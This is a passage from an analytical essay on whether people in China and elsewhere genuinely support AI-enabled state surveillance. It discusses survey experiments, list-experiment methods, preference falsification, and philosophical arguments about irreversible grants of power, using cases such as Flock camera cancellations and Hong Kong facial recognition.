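The experiments suggest that the answer depends on the kind of surveillance. Chinese respondents' support for street cameras seems sturdy, at least against the facts that researchers have tried. Very few support the analysis of phone use, even before hearing such facts. Majorities support social credit and the Russian platform, but those majorities shrink or disappear depending on which examples people hear. Approval of cameras therefore doesn't establish approval of surveillance-heavy governance, because AI-enabled monitoring gets much of its power from linking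 camera footage to phone and payment records.

### Whether a short text informs anyone

The texts in these experiments take a minute or two to read or hear, and respondents give their opinions immediately afterwards. Guo and Kostka acknowledge that a single session can't show whether the effect lasts. They estimate that 40% to 80% of the effect on attitudes came from people feeling less happy and secure. A critic could say that the texts frighten people more than they inform them, but if people felt secure because they thought nobody was reading their messages, it is sensible for them to feel less secure when they learn that somebody is.

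In a real campaign, supporters of the system would reply that the courts are watching, that such cases are rare, or that the critic was really a fraudster, and some of the people who had changed their minds would change them back. The effects found in the experiments would then be too large. They may also be too small, because some respondents in the control groups already know about the repressive uses. Karpa and Rochlitz make a similar point about their own control group, since the words "violate law and order" already hint at misuse.

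A campaign gives people weeks to hear objections, ask questions and talk to others. Dutch voters had such a campaign in 2018 and rejected a law, although its supporters had led in every poll. No experiment of this kind has followed people through a comparable campaign in China, where opponents could not safely campaign.

### Whether critical descriptions are neutral

Defenders of social credit can also object that the researchers chose an unrepresentative example. Liang and colleagues (2018), who traced the agencies and companies building the system, found that it dealt mainly with financial and commercial conduct rather than politics. A student who reads about a punished critic may conclude that social credit exists mostly to punish critics, and would then be less well informed in that one respect than before.

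But the example is real. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China* says that the behaviour that harms people's local records often includes protesting or spreading unsanctioned information online. Chen and Zhan took their cases from Chinese state media, and at the end gave respondents links to the reports. In one case, officials had used Covid health codes to stop people from travelling to withdraw their own money from banks. The facts were sound, but the wording was less so, because the text said that the state had "exploited" its tools to "suppress dissent", which judges the case as well as describing it.

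In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) gave 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of social credit, and separately varied whether the system was said to monitor financial or social behaviour. Support was lower among those given the Western account, but only when the system monitored social behaviour. If critical language alone turned people against social credit, it should have lowered support for the financial version too. Respondents seem to have considered what the system did and accepted the criticism only where it fitted.

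The descriptions given to the control groups are not neutral either. Chen and Zhan told all their participants that criminals can hardly escape the "Sky Net" of cameras, which is also a slogan. A better test would have supporters and opponents each write an account and show participants both, as official booklets do before a Swiss referendum. Participants would also learn how often the authorities use the system against critics and how often against people who don't pay their debts, but a government that punishes critics has little reason to publish those figures.

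Even a perfectly fair description covers only the uses that exist or somebody has thought of. The platform Karpa and Rochlitz described to Americans in 2022 was hypothetical. Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that the scenario has since become reality, with immigration officers using an app to scan faces in the street and the government drawing on health records from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Patients had given Medicaid those records to see a doctor.

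## Whether stated support is sincere

Telling people more about surveillance and then asking their opinion works only if they answer honestly, and Guo and Kostka thought some of their Chinese respondents might not have done so.

A favourable survey answer can mislead because the person secretly dislikes the cameras, or because they like them only because they have adjusted to living under them. Researchers can estimate how many people are hiding an opinion, but their methods can't detect adjustment, because people who have adjusted aren't hiding anything. Philosophers disagree about whether outsiders should discount what such people say.

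### Why people hide their opinions

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating an opinion one does not hold because the true one is risky or unwelcome. In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85% of voters had backed its candidates. Ten months later, in a free election, the renamed ruling party won 16.4%. Officials had rigged the 1989 count, but many voters had also feigned support, because using the polling booth instead of folding the ballot in the open drew attention.

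Kuran explained in 1991 how apparent support can vanish quickly. Suppose that nine of ten neighbours privately dislike a camera network. The first complains whatever the others do. The second and third will each complain only if two others already have, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on to the ninth, who needs eight. So only the first complains, and the network seems to have 90% support. Suppose the second neighbour then becomes slightly braver and needs only one other. That makes two complaints, which is enough for the third neighbour, and soon all nine are complaining, although nobody's opinion of the cameras has changed.

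The model shows that 90% stated support is compatible with 90% private dislike. Whether any real population is like this is a separate question. According to Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, people misreport a view only if four things are true:

- They have somebody in mind who might care about the answer.
- They believe that this person or organisation could find out what they said.
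- They think they know which answer it prefers.
- They expect to suffer for giving a different one.

Someone in China who uses a phone to answer questions about phone monitoring could easily believe all four. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports never having heard of anyone there getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents usually can't tell who is asking or whether the government will see their replies. Truex also quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer, which would distort the results even if nobody was afraid.

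People may also worry more about their fellow citizens than the police. In September 2023, the Chinese government invited comments on a draft law against clothing and speech that hurt "national sentiments". Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, studied about 2,100 people. They showed some of them one-minute videos for or against the law, and offered to pass everyone's comments to the government anonymously. Among those who saw no video, 11.4% sent criticism. A nationalist video lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, and a critical one raised it by 6.6.

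Participants tended to think that others were less tolerant of the law's critics than they themselves were. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told people what earlier participants had said about such critics, and the more emotional nationalist video then no longer affected who sent comments. Another 312 people showed no significant expectation that the government would go after critics. Some people seem to have kept quiet because they misjudged how tolerant others were, much as in Kuran's model.

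### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing it. For example, researchers might show a random half of their respondents four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four statements and a fifth, "I would object if the police read my messages".

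Suppose people with the short list agree with 2.10 statements on average, and people with the long list agree with 2.75. People got their lists at random, so the harmless statements should account for about 2.10 in both groups. The extra 0.65 must come from the fifth statement, which means about 65% of people agree with it. Nobody can tell which people they are, because someone who answers "three" might have agreed with any three.

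The method has several weaknesses:

- **Wide margins.** Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that 2,000 people would typically give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The 65% in the example therefore means somewhere between 57% and 73%. Matching the direct question's precision would take 28,000 people.
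- **Ceiling and floor effects.** Anyone who agrees with all five statements has to answer "five", which gives them away, so they may say "four". If the list asks about support for a leader, the revealing answer is zero. Researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject all together.
- **Distrust of anonymity.** Some respondents see what the list is for, or assume that the state is watching anyway, and still give the safe answer. The method would then miss some of the concealment, and it would miss most where people fear surveillance most.
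- **Careless answers.** Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one. The difference is 0.5, so careless respondents pull every estimate towards 50%.

Noise can make a list experiment less accurate than a direct question. Blair and colleagues examined 264 list experiments and found that 98 were so small that asking directly would probably have come closer to the truth, even though some people would have lied.

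### How much support people in China exaggerate

Results for China vary widely. Wenfang Tang found almost no concealment in a national survey in 2012–13. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points on four common measures, though Truex gives their result as 24.5 to 26.5. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found gaps at least that large in 2020. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang's 2018 survey produced results in between. Li, Lü and colleagues' *The shadow of social desirability bias* (2026) used answers from more than 12,000 people to estimate trust in county officials.

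| Study | What people judged | Support, asked directly | Support, by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Local government | 72% | 67% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | China's system of government | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| Li and colleagues | County officials | 38% | 23% |

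Tang's small gap may come partly from interviewing people face to face, since interviewers have seen respondents count off the items on their fingers. Most of the larger gaps come from online samples, but Li and colleagues also interviewed people face to face and found a gap of about 14 points. Their comparison is rougher because the direct answers came from a different survey a year earlier, and they had to choose a cutoff for trust, which they set at 6 out of 10 or higher.

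Careless answers can't easily explain the largest gaps. For random answers alone to turn 95% support for Xi into 67%, about three in five respondents would have had to pick numbers at random. Carter, Carter and Schick also asked about protest. When asked directly, only 8% of those who wouldn't protest gave fear as the reason, but the list method indicated that fear kept almost 40% of respondents from protesting. If the list method merely undercounted everything, its figure would have been lower than the direct one.

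Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Wealthier and urban people were also among the strongest approvers of social credit in Kostka's 2019 survey, so they may have expressed part of that approval out of caution. However, Li and colleagues found similar exaggeration in every group except the poorest fifth.

Their study also suggests that a survey can be wrong about why people approve of something, as well as about how many do. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension reported more trust in county officials, as they would if they were grateful for the benefits. This pattern disappeared in the list experiment.

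Other evidence suggests that concealment is limited. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a study of how to measure repression, cites recent work that found less preference falsification than scholars commonly assume. Some of that work looks at how often people refuse to answer. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen found that people in many authoritarian countries are no more likely to skip political questions than people elsewhere. China was an exception, where they estimated that roughly 10% did not feel comfortable revealing their views of the regime. But Li and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that less educated and poorer people tend to skip sensitive questions, while better-off people tend to answer them falsely. A low refusal rate among educated city-dwellers is therefore weak evidence that they are answering honestly.

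### A warning from Russia

Researchers found much less concealment in Russia, at least at first. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022) describes a January 2015 survey in which people given a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when the researchers asked directly. Across four such experiments that year, the gap between the two estimates averaged about 7 points, and most of it could have been due to chance.

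When they repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, the gap had grown to between 9 and 24 points. This looked like growing fear, since the authorities had just jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and detained many demonstrators. But the researchers had also asked about people whom Russians could safely dislike:

| Politician (2021) | Support, asked directly | Support, by list |
|---|---|---|
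| Vladimir Putin (June) | 69% | 46–48% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader who died in 1982 | 61% | 39% |
| Fidel Castro | 56% | 34% |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist presidential candidate | 30% | 18% |

Presumably few people in Russia were afraid to admit disliking Castro, yet his measured support fell by as much as Putin's, so something about the method was probably lowering the figures. Frye and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note that interviewers had switched from paper to tablets. They write that without these checks they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims about Putin.

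The same caution applies to the Chinese gaps. A gap of 15 or 20 points is hard to interpret unless the same survey also asked about someone respondents had no reason to lie about. The rise in admitted fear of protest is better evidence of concealment, because this flaw would have lowered that figure.

Blair and colleagues combined 21 studies from authoritarian countries and found that people overstated support for their rulers by 14 points on average. The amount varied a lot with circumstances, and they expect the true figure to lie between 4 and 24 points in about half of cases. They stopped collecting studies at the end of 2017, before the Russian checks, so some of the 14 points may come from the list method itself. But the method does not produce a gap on every topic, because they found hardly any difference between lists and direct questions on racial and religious prejudice, where they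 had expected people to lie.

### Whether people hide their views of surveillance itself

All these figures concern rulers, officials and systems of government. A person can trust the central government but hate the camera outside their door, or the reverse. List experiments on surveillance are much harder to find. *Body-Worn Cameras and Policing* (Bromberg, Charbonneau and Smith, 2018) uses one to study support for police body cameras, but those cameras also record the police, and people often want them for that reason.

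Some evidence suggests that Chinese respondents do say what they think about surveillance. On average, respondents to Chen and Zhan's survey supported street cameras but opposed the analysis of what people do on their phones. If everyone had been giving the safe answer, support should have been high for every kind of monitoring. The survey had no neutral option, and about half of those who started it finished, which is normal for surveys on harmless subjects such as marketing.

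This doesn't prove that the support for cameras was sincere. The most frightened respondents could have approved of everything while braver ones objected to the phone monitoring. Nicholson and Huang found a similar mixture when they asked about the 2018 removal of the presidential term limit. Among people who took a side, 40% did not support it even when asked directly, so many were willing to disagree openly. Yet the list experiment put support at about 37%, compared with 60% under direct questioning, so others were concealing their views.

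A list experiment on face-matching cameras would not be hard to design. Researchers could add the cameras to a list of things people might approve of, and check the method by repeating the experiment with something uncontroversial, such as cycle lanes. They would need well over 2,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point gap.

### Preferences that adjust to what is available

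Even perfect anonymity wouldn't reveal how people came to hold their opinions. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is a sincere preference formed by adjusting to limited options. Elster's fox adjusts without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately learns to want less or who changes their mind because of new information.

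Elster suggested that adaptive preferences should reverse when the options change, whereas preferences based on experience should last. Suppose a woman who has lived with street cameras for ten years says that privacy is overrated. The city could switch the cameras off for a year and ask her again, though few governments that rely on surveillance are likely to try this. Her earlier view was probably adaptive if she liked being unobserved, but probably not if she wanted the cameras back because somebody had broken into her flat.

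Martha Nussbaum looks more at what people lack than at how they came to accept it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and did not see their situation as wrong until a government programme taught them otherwise. She concludes that contentment is a poor measure of justice, and lists capabilities that everyone should have, including taking part in politics and speaking freely. On this view, something is wrong if surveillance makes criticism too dangerous, even if people sincerely don't mind. Nussbaum does not insist, however, that people use these capabilities.

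One objection is that dismissing people's support as a product of their upbringing insults them. For example, a resident might say that the cameras let her walk home safely at night, and a foreigner might reply that she only thinks so because of where she grew up. Uma Narayan objected similarly in 2002 to Western descriptions of veiled women in Old Delhi as dupes. The women were well aware of the drawbacks and benefits of veiling.

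Foreigners' preferences are also shaped by their circumstances. Someone who grew up with honest police and reliable courts may value privacy partly because they never had to give up much for it. If being shaped by circumstances were enough to discredit an opinion, hardly anyone's opinion would count.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but drops the assumption that people who have them can't think for themselves. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if bad conditions helped to form it, and if the person would probably give it up under better ones. Many preferences that look adaptive are sensible bargains. The Detroit residents who called surveillance "better than nothing" knew they were settling for less. Khader recommends asking people about their reasons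 and working with them rather than overruling them.

This version seems the most useful for judging surveillance, because it requires evidence about the particular people and lets them respond. But under heavy surveillance, people who would prefer something else may have good reason not to say so.

### When punishment makes people approve of punishing

A government may be able to shape opinions by punishing speech, even without propaganda. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Authoritarian cue effect of state repression*, described six cases of online speech to people in China and asked them to guess whether the police had punished the speakers. They then told some participants that the police had detained all six speakers. Those participants judged the speech more harmful to society than the others did and tended to want stricter regulation of online speech. The researchers ran the experiment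 three times, with about 3,000 people in total, and published the full study in 2025.

They argue that people take punishment as a sign that the punished behaviour must be harmful. Repression would then help to justify itself, since each arrest makes the next one look more reasonable. The inference can be reasonable, because where the police are honest, someone who suspects an arrested neighbour of doing something wrong will often be right. It goes wrong when the police punish people for harmless things.

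Fear could produce the same answers. Respondents who have just learned that the police detain people for what they say online have a new reason to be careful in an online survey. Some of them may have hidden their opinions rather than changed them.

The result can also be reconciled with the experiments in which Chinese support for social credit and digital surveillance fell after people read about their use against critics. Zhu and colleagues asked about the speech and how strictly to regulate it, while the other experiments asked about the tools. A person could decide that a detained blogger must have done something wrong and still not want the government reading everyone's messages.

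Support may also depend on the range of things a government controls. Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science research, describes two Chinese experiments on censorship. People who saw that the authorities also censor non-political material supported censorship more than people who saw only political examples. If surveillance works similarly, people would more readily accept a network's occasional use against protesters when it mostly catches car thieves.

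### What an outsider may infer

Concealment would have to be very large to turn most reported majorities into minorities. The table starts from the Chinese approval figures for social credit and facial recognition in Kostka's surveys, and subtracts the gaps that researchers have found for political leaders. Nobody has shown that the same corrections apply to surveillance, so this is only an illustration:

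| | Reported support | Less 4 points (Tang) | Less 14 points (average of 21 studies) | Less 25 points (larger Chinese gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social credit | 80% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
| Facial recognition | 67% | 63% | 53% | 42% |

Social credit keeps majority support under every correction, and facial recognition loses it only under the largest. An outsider who claims that the Chinese population secretly rejects these systems would be going well beyond the evidence, as would a government that reports 80% support as if it came from a secret ballot. Truex similarly concludes that support for the Communist Party is almost certainly inflated but still broad.

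A majority may sincerely support a system without having chosen it. If 66% of people approve of a system they were never allowed to refuse, they are like Hume's passenger, who might be happy on the ship but didn't choose to board it. Their approval still matters, because removing the system would disappoint most of them, but it doesn't show what they would have decided if opponents had been free to campaign. Dutch polls got the 2018 referendum wrong even though voters had no reason to fear the pollsters.

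## Whether the choice can be taken back

Suppose a population knew what the cameras would record, said what it really thought and approved them in a fair vote, but ten years later most people regret it. If they can vote the cameras out, as League City did, the original decision was an ordinary mistake. If they can't, they gave up the power to reverse their decision, which is a larger loss than privacy, and it is less clear that they were entitled to give that up.

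### Mill on selling oneself

John Stuart Mill thought that society should not interfere with choices that affect only the person making them. But he made an exception in *On Liberty* (1859) for a man who sells himself as a slave, and thought the law was right to treat such a contract as void. The exception follows from his reason for the rule:

1. Society leaves a man's voluntary choices alone because they are evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least bearable.
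2. If he stays in a situation he could leave, his staying is further evidence of the same kind.
3. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices in a single act. From then on, his staying shows nothing about what he wants.
4. So the reason for respecting his choices does not support this one.

Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free". His argument doesn't assume that a man who sells himself into slavery was foolish or will be unhappy, so it also applies to a contented slave.

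Mill thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and doubted that any contract, except one about money, should leave no way out. He accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their own freedom, and that anyone who encourages others to rely on a promise owes them something if he breaks it. A city that removes its cameras might owe something to a shopkeeper who took a lease because of them, but that isn't a reason to keep the cameras for ever.

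### From one person to a whole people

Mill's point about evidence carries over easily, since it is close to Hume's about the passenger who couldn't leave the ship.

Mill's argument is in one respect stronger for a people than for a person, because a majority that gives the government a permanent power gives away other people's freedom as well as its own. Mill let groups regulate by agreement whatever concerns only themselves, as long as they all still agree. But a camera network also films those who voted against it, and Mill denied that anyone should be free to do as he likes "in acting for another".

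On the other hand, surveillance takes away much less than slavery does. People under surveillance can still change jobs, marry and move house. Mill's argument applies only if they also give up the means of reversing their decision. A system that lets the police see who is organising a petition against it interferes with those means, while speed cameras do not.

Mill's remedy is also harder to apply to surveillance. A slave owner may need a court to enforce the contract, so the court can defeat it by refusing. A government that already runs a camera network doesn't need a court's help to keep it. The network can become permanent even if no law makes it so and the population never votes to give up its power to withdraw, because the population loses that power if opponents can no longer organise.

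### Later generations

Children born after the vote never agreed to the surveillance. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson raised this problem about laws in general. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead by then.

Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people could not plan their lives if all their laws kept expiring. He thought people's assent to old laws could be inferred if they did not openly dissent. That inference is reasonable where dissent is safe, but under heavy surveillance people may be silent because they agree or because they are afraid.

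Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put them on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020 after renewing them several times. The National Security Agency had used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it. For most of the time the programme ran, the public didn't know it existed, so they could not have demanded its end.

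### Democracies that protect themselves

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled the Nazis, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) that democracies should not let their enemies use democratic freedoms to abolish them. Fascist parties had used free speech and elections to win power and then abolished both. Loewenstein wanted democracies to ban private armies and, if necessary, parties. West Germany's 1949 constitution went further and protected human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from any amendment, however large the majority. On this view, a people may vote for surveillance unless it would make the next election meaningless.

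The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen objected in 1932 that a democracy which maintains itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. The usual reply is that a majority which abolishes elections takes the choice away from every later majority, so stopping it protects more democratic choices than it overrides. That reply works only if the measure would prevent later choices, and people will disagree about whether a particular camera network would.

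Loewenstein's programme could also justify surveillance, since it included a trained political police to discover and control anti-democratic movements. In 1970 West Germany's Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, a constitutional amendment that allowed secret phone-tapping under the supervision of a parliamentary body instead of the courts. The majority relied partly on democracy's right to defend itself. A government can use the same argument to keep its monitoring in place by calling its opponents enemies of democracy.

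### Unfree under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In his view, one person dominates another if only his own judgement could stop him from interfering in the other's choices. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind.

Horňanová's *How to be free when the state is watching?* (2024) applies Pettit's view to mass surveillance. A government that can look up anyone's past movements has power over them even if it never does so. Horňanová concludes that Pettit's view explains the danger better than the common liberal view, which counts people as free until somebody interferes with them.

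Liberals such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If there is almost no chance that officials will use a record against someone, that person can do almost everything they could do before. And if the mere ability to interfere made people unfree, everybody would always be unfree, since any group of neighbours could gang up on one person. Liberals can also object to the recording itself. Horňanová sets out Charles Fried's argument that people form friendships partly by choosing what to tell whom, and that surveillance takes away some of that choice whether or not an arrest follows.

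Pettit does not object to power that people control, so cameras could be compatible with freedom as he understands it if courts and voters can restrain the people who run them. His view, much like Mill's, therefore depends on whether the choice can be revoked. The liberal view instead depends on a probability that voters would have to estimate for governments that don't exist yet.

### A 3% risk every year

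If a government that would abuse the network has a 3% chance of taking office each year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years is 0.97^30, or about 40%. The chance of at least one abusive government in that time is therefore about 60%.

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 78% |

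The 3% is invented, and the sum treats each year as independent, although bad governments often come in clusters after a crisis. But even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about a one in four chance over 30 years. So someone who completely trusts the present government still has a reason to worry about a permanent grant of power, because later governments will inherit it.

Being able to withdraw the power makes a considerable difference. If voters foresaw half of the abusive governments and dismantled the network in time, the yearly risk would fall to 1.5% and the 30-year risk to 36%. They would also have a better chance of removing the abusive governments they failed to foresee.

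Defenders of surveillance could answer that an abusive government would build its own cameras anyway. It probably would, but that would take time, and the new cameras couldn't show who had met whom before it came to power. Defenders could also point out that the same arithmetic applies to the dangers surveillance prevents. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that only monitoring could stop would come to 26% over 30 years. A voter who believed in a risk of that size might reasonably accept the risk of an abusive government.

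### How monitoring can keep itself in place

In Kuran's example of nine neighbours who privately dislike a camera network, the protest spreads only because one of them complains first. If the police identify and silence that person early, they don't have to frighten all nine, because the other eight never see anyone complain.

Surveillance could also make the rest of the population worse off, as the political scientist Xu Xu explains in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Rulers who can't tell who their opponents are have to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example with public services. Once they can identify the committed opponents, they can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems, which arrived in different counties at different times. Arrests of activists and spending on public security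 rose, while the provision of public goods fell. People who had accepted monitoring in return for better services would not have got them.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Directly comparing unrest in places with more and less of the software is therefore misleading, because the places with the most are often the ones where people protest most.

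The researchers got around this by using the weather. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather affected whether it also broke out in a particular place. They checked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition:

- An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. If the weather would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents, it brought six.
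- A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by half.
- Cameras alone did not suppress unrest.
- Facial recognition that other public bodies bought, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run places.

Although nobody controlled the weather, police chose whether to buy the software, and those who bought it may also be getting tougher in other ways. The main estimate meets the usual standard for ruling out chance in some versions of the analysis and narrowly misses it in others. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and most of the unrest remains after a reduction of a quarter.

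Their results also suggest that unrest can lead police to fund better surveillance. A company had produced about 49% more software within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

### People who censor themselves

A population can't withdraw a surveillance power if people are afraid to discuss it. Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. After Snowden's revelations in June 2013, views fell by about a fifth, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries over the same period. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

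Reading about the Taliban is legal, yet these people avoided it. Interest in terrorism may have been declining anyway, but that is a weaker explanation because both studies compared sensitive subjects with less sensitive ones.

Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment with 255 Americans, published in 2016, in which some participants read a reminder that the government monitors the internet. She then asked how willing they would be to discuss US air strikes on Facebook. The reminder made many of them less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed, especially those who considered the surveillance justified. The sample was small, and people don't always do what they say they would. But if the result holds more widely, the people who accepted surveillance would be among the least likely to speak against it later.

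Schneier and Penney argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) that surveillance can also stop people from developing new opinions. Same-sex relationships and marijuana became acceptable partly because some people broke the law and others saw that it did little harm. If software had caught every offence, fewer people would have had the chance to change their minds. The essay offers no data for this, and both changes happened while police were still arresting people. But enforcement was patchy then, and AI monitoring could make it much more consistent.

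Some effects of surveillance last after a society has ended it. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared East German counties on either side of district borders, because the Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited informers. After reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted institutions and each other less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

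### Officials who might refuse

The Stasi's informers could not save the government they worked for. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not attack them. Mill had described a quieter form of refusal in Russia, where the Czar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials as a group. They had a "tacit veto" because they could fail to carry out his decrees.

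Software could weaken that veto, which is why Amodei and others fear that AI-enabled autocracies might become almost impossible to overthrow. Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't see everything they do, and that AI is making civil servants easier to watch. Governments may also need fewer of them. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

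Officials have sometimes resisted surveillance successfully. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky also argues that rulers who replace officials with software come to depend on a few engineers, who could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler noticing. This is a real danger for a dictator but does little for the population, because engineers who help a rival into power don't give anyone else the ability to switch off the surveillance.

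Surveillance can also identify protesters without stopping them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that autocrats still need people to use force, and those people can disobey. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that protests spread to all 31 provinces in January 2026, and that the government survived by killing possibly more than 30,000 people. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, but the government still found enough people willing to shoot.

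### American cities that cancelled

American local governments have shown that people can take back a power to monitor them. Between 2021 and early September 2026, more than 200 cities and counties ended contracts with Flock Safety, the number-plate camera company, and more than 90 of them did so in August 2026, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The count comes from Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Texas and Florida also restricted the cameras' use. Flock has said that more than 5,000 communities use its products, so most have kept them.

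Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its license plate readers and decided not to hire another company, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. But other companies sell similar equipment, so another city that cancels its contract may only be changing suppliers. Cameras can also keep collecting data after a city tries to stop them. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, officials put bags over the cameras and later disclosed that they were still capturing drivers' data, according to a news digest, Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026).

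These reversals suggest that surveillance can be removed after it is installed. But in these cases the cities had a few dozen cameras at most, newspapers that reported police misuse, and councillors who could lose their seats. In November 2026, Hong Kong's police announced that they would add AI facial recognition to the city's camera network. An inspector must approve each search, but voters have no practical way to elect a legislature that would cancel the plan, because the authorities have vetted every candidate since 2021.

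### Why some China scholars doubt that AI makes dictatorship permanent

Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, who study censorship and repression in China, told Truex that they don't expect AI to settle the contest between governments and citizens. Pan noted that China was already using mass surveillance and pre-emptive arrests before it had language models. Roberts described a cycle in which people learn how the monitoring works and find ways around it, and the government then monitors them more. Citizens could also use AI to search thousands of official documents for evidence of corruption. That work once required an organisation, which the authorities could shut down.

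Repression may also spoil the data that AI learns from. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that frightened people stop writing what they think, which leaves software with fewer examples of dissent. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested this with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately where censorship and repression had been heavier, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem. This evidence concerns only text, though, and a camera can recognise a known organiser's face even if that person is careful about what they write.

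Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more generally that software for finding potential dissidents among millions of strangers has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as live facial recognition, and that the false alarms create resentment. They say better AI can't remove this trade-off. It could still make both kinds of error much rarer, and Roberts suggested that greater accuracy might reduce the backlash. Pan has found that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat, so the trade-off may trouble them less than it would an elected government.

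According to Pan, China's Covid restrictions provoked a backlash in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Monitoring that harms only a few people might never provoke one. That November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions. It soon switched off the phone app that had tracked people's journeys. So Chinese citizens helped to end one form of monitoring without a vote, but the police detained some of the protesters, and the street cameras stayed.

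## Withholding the technology: export controls and their limits

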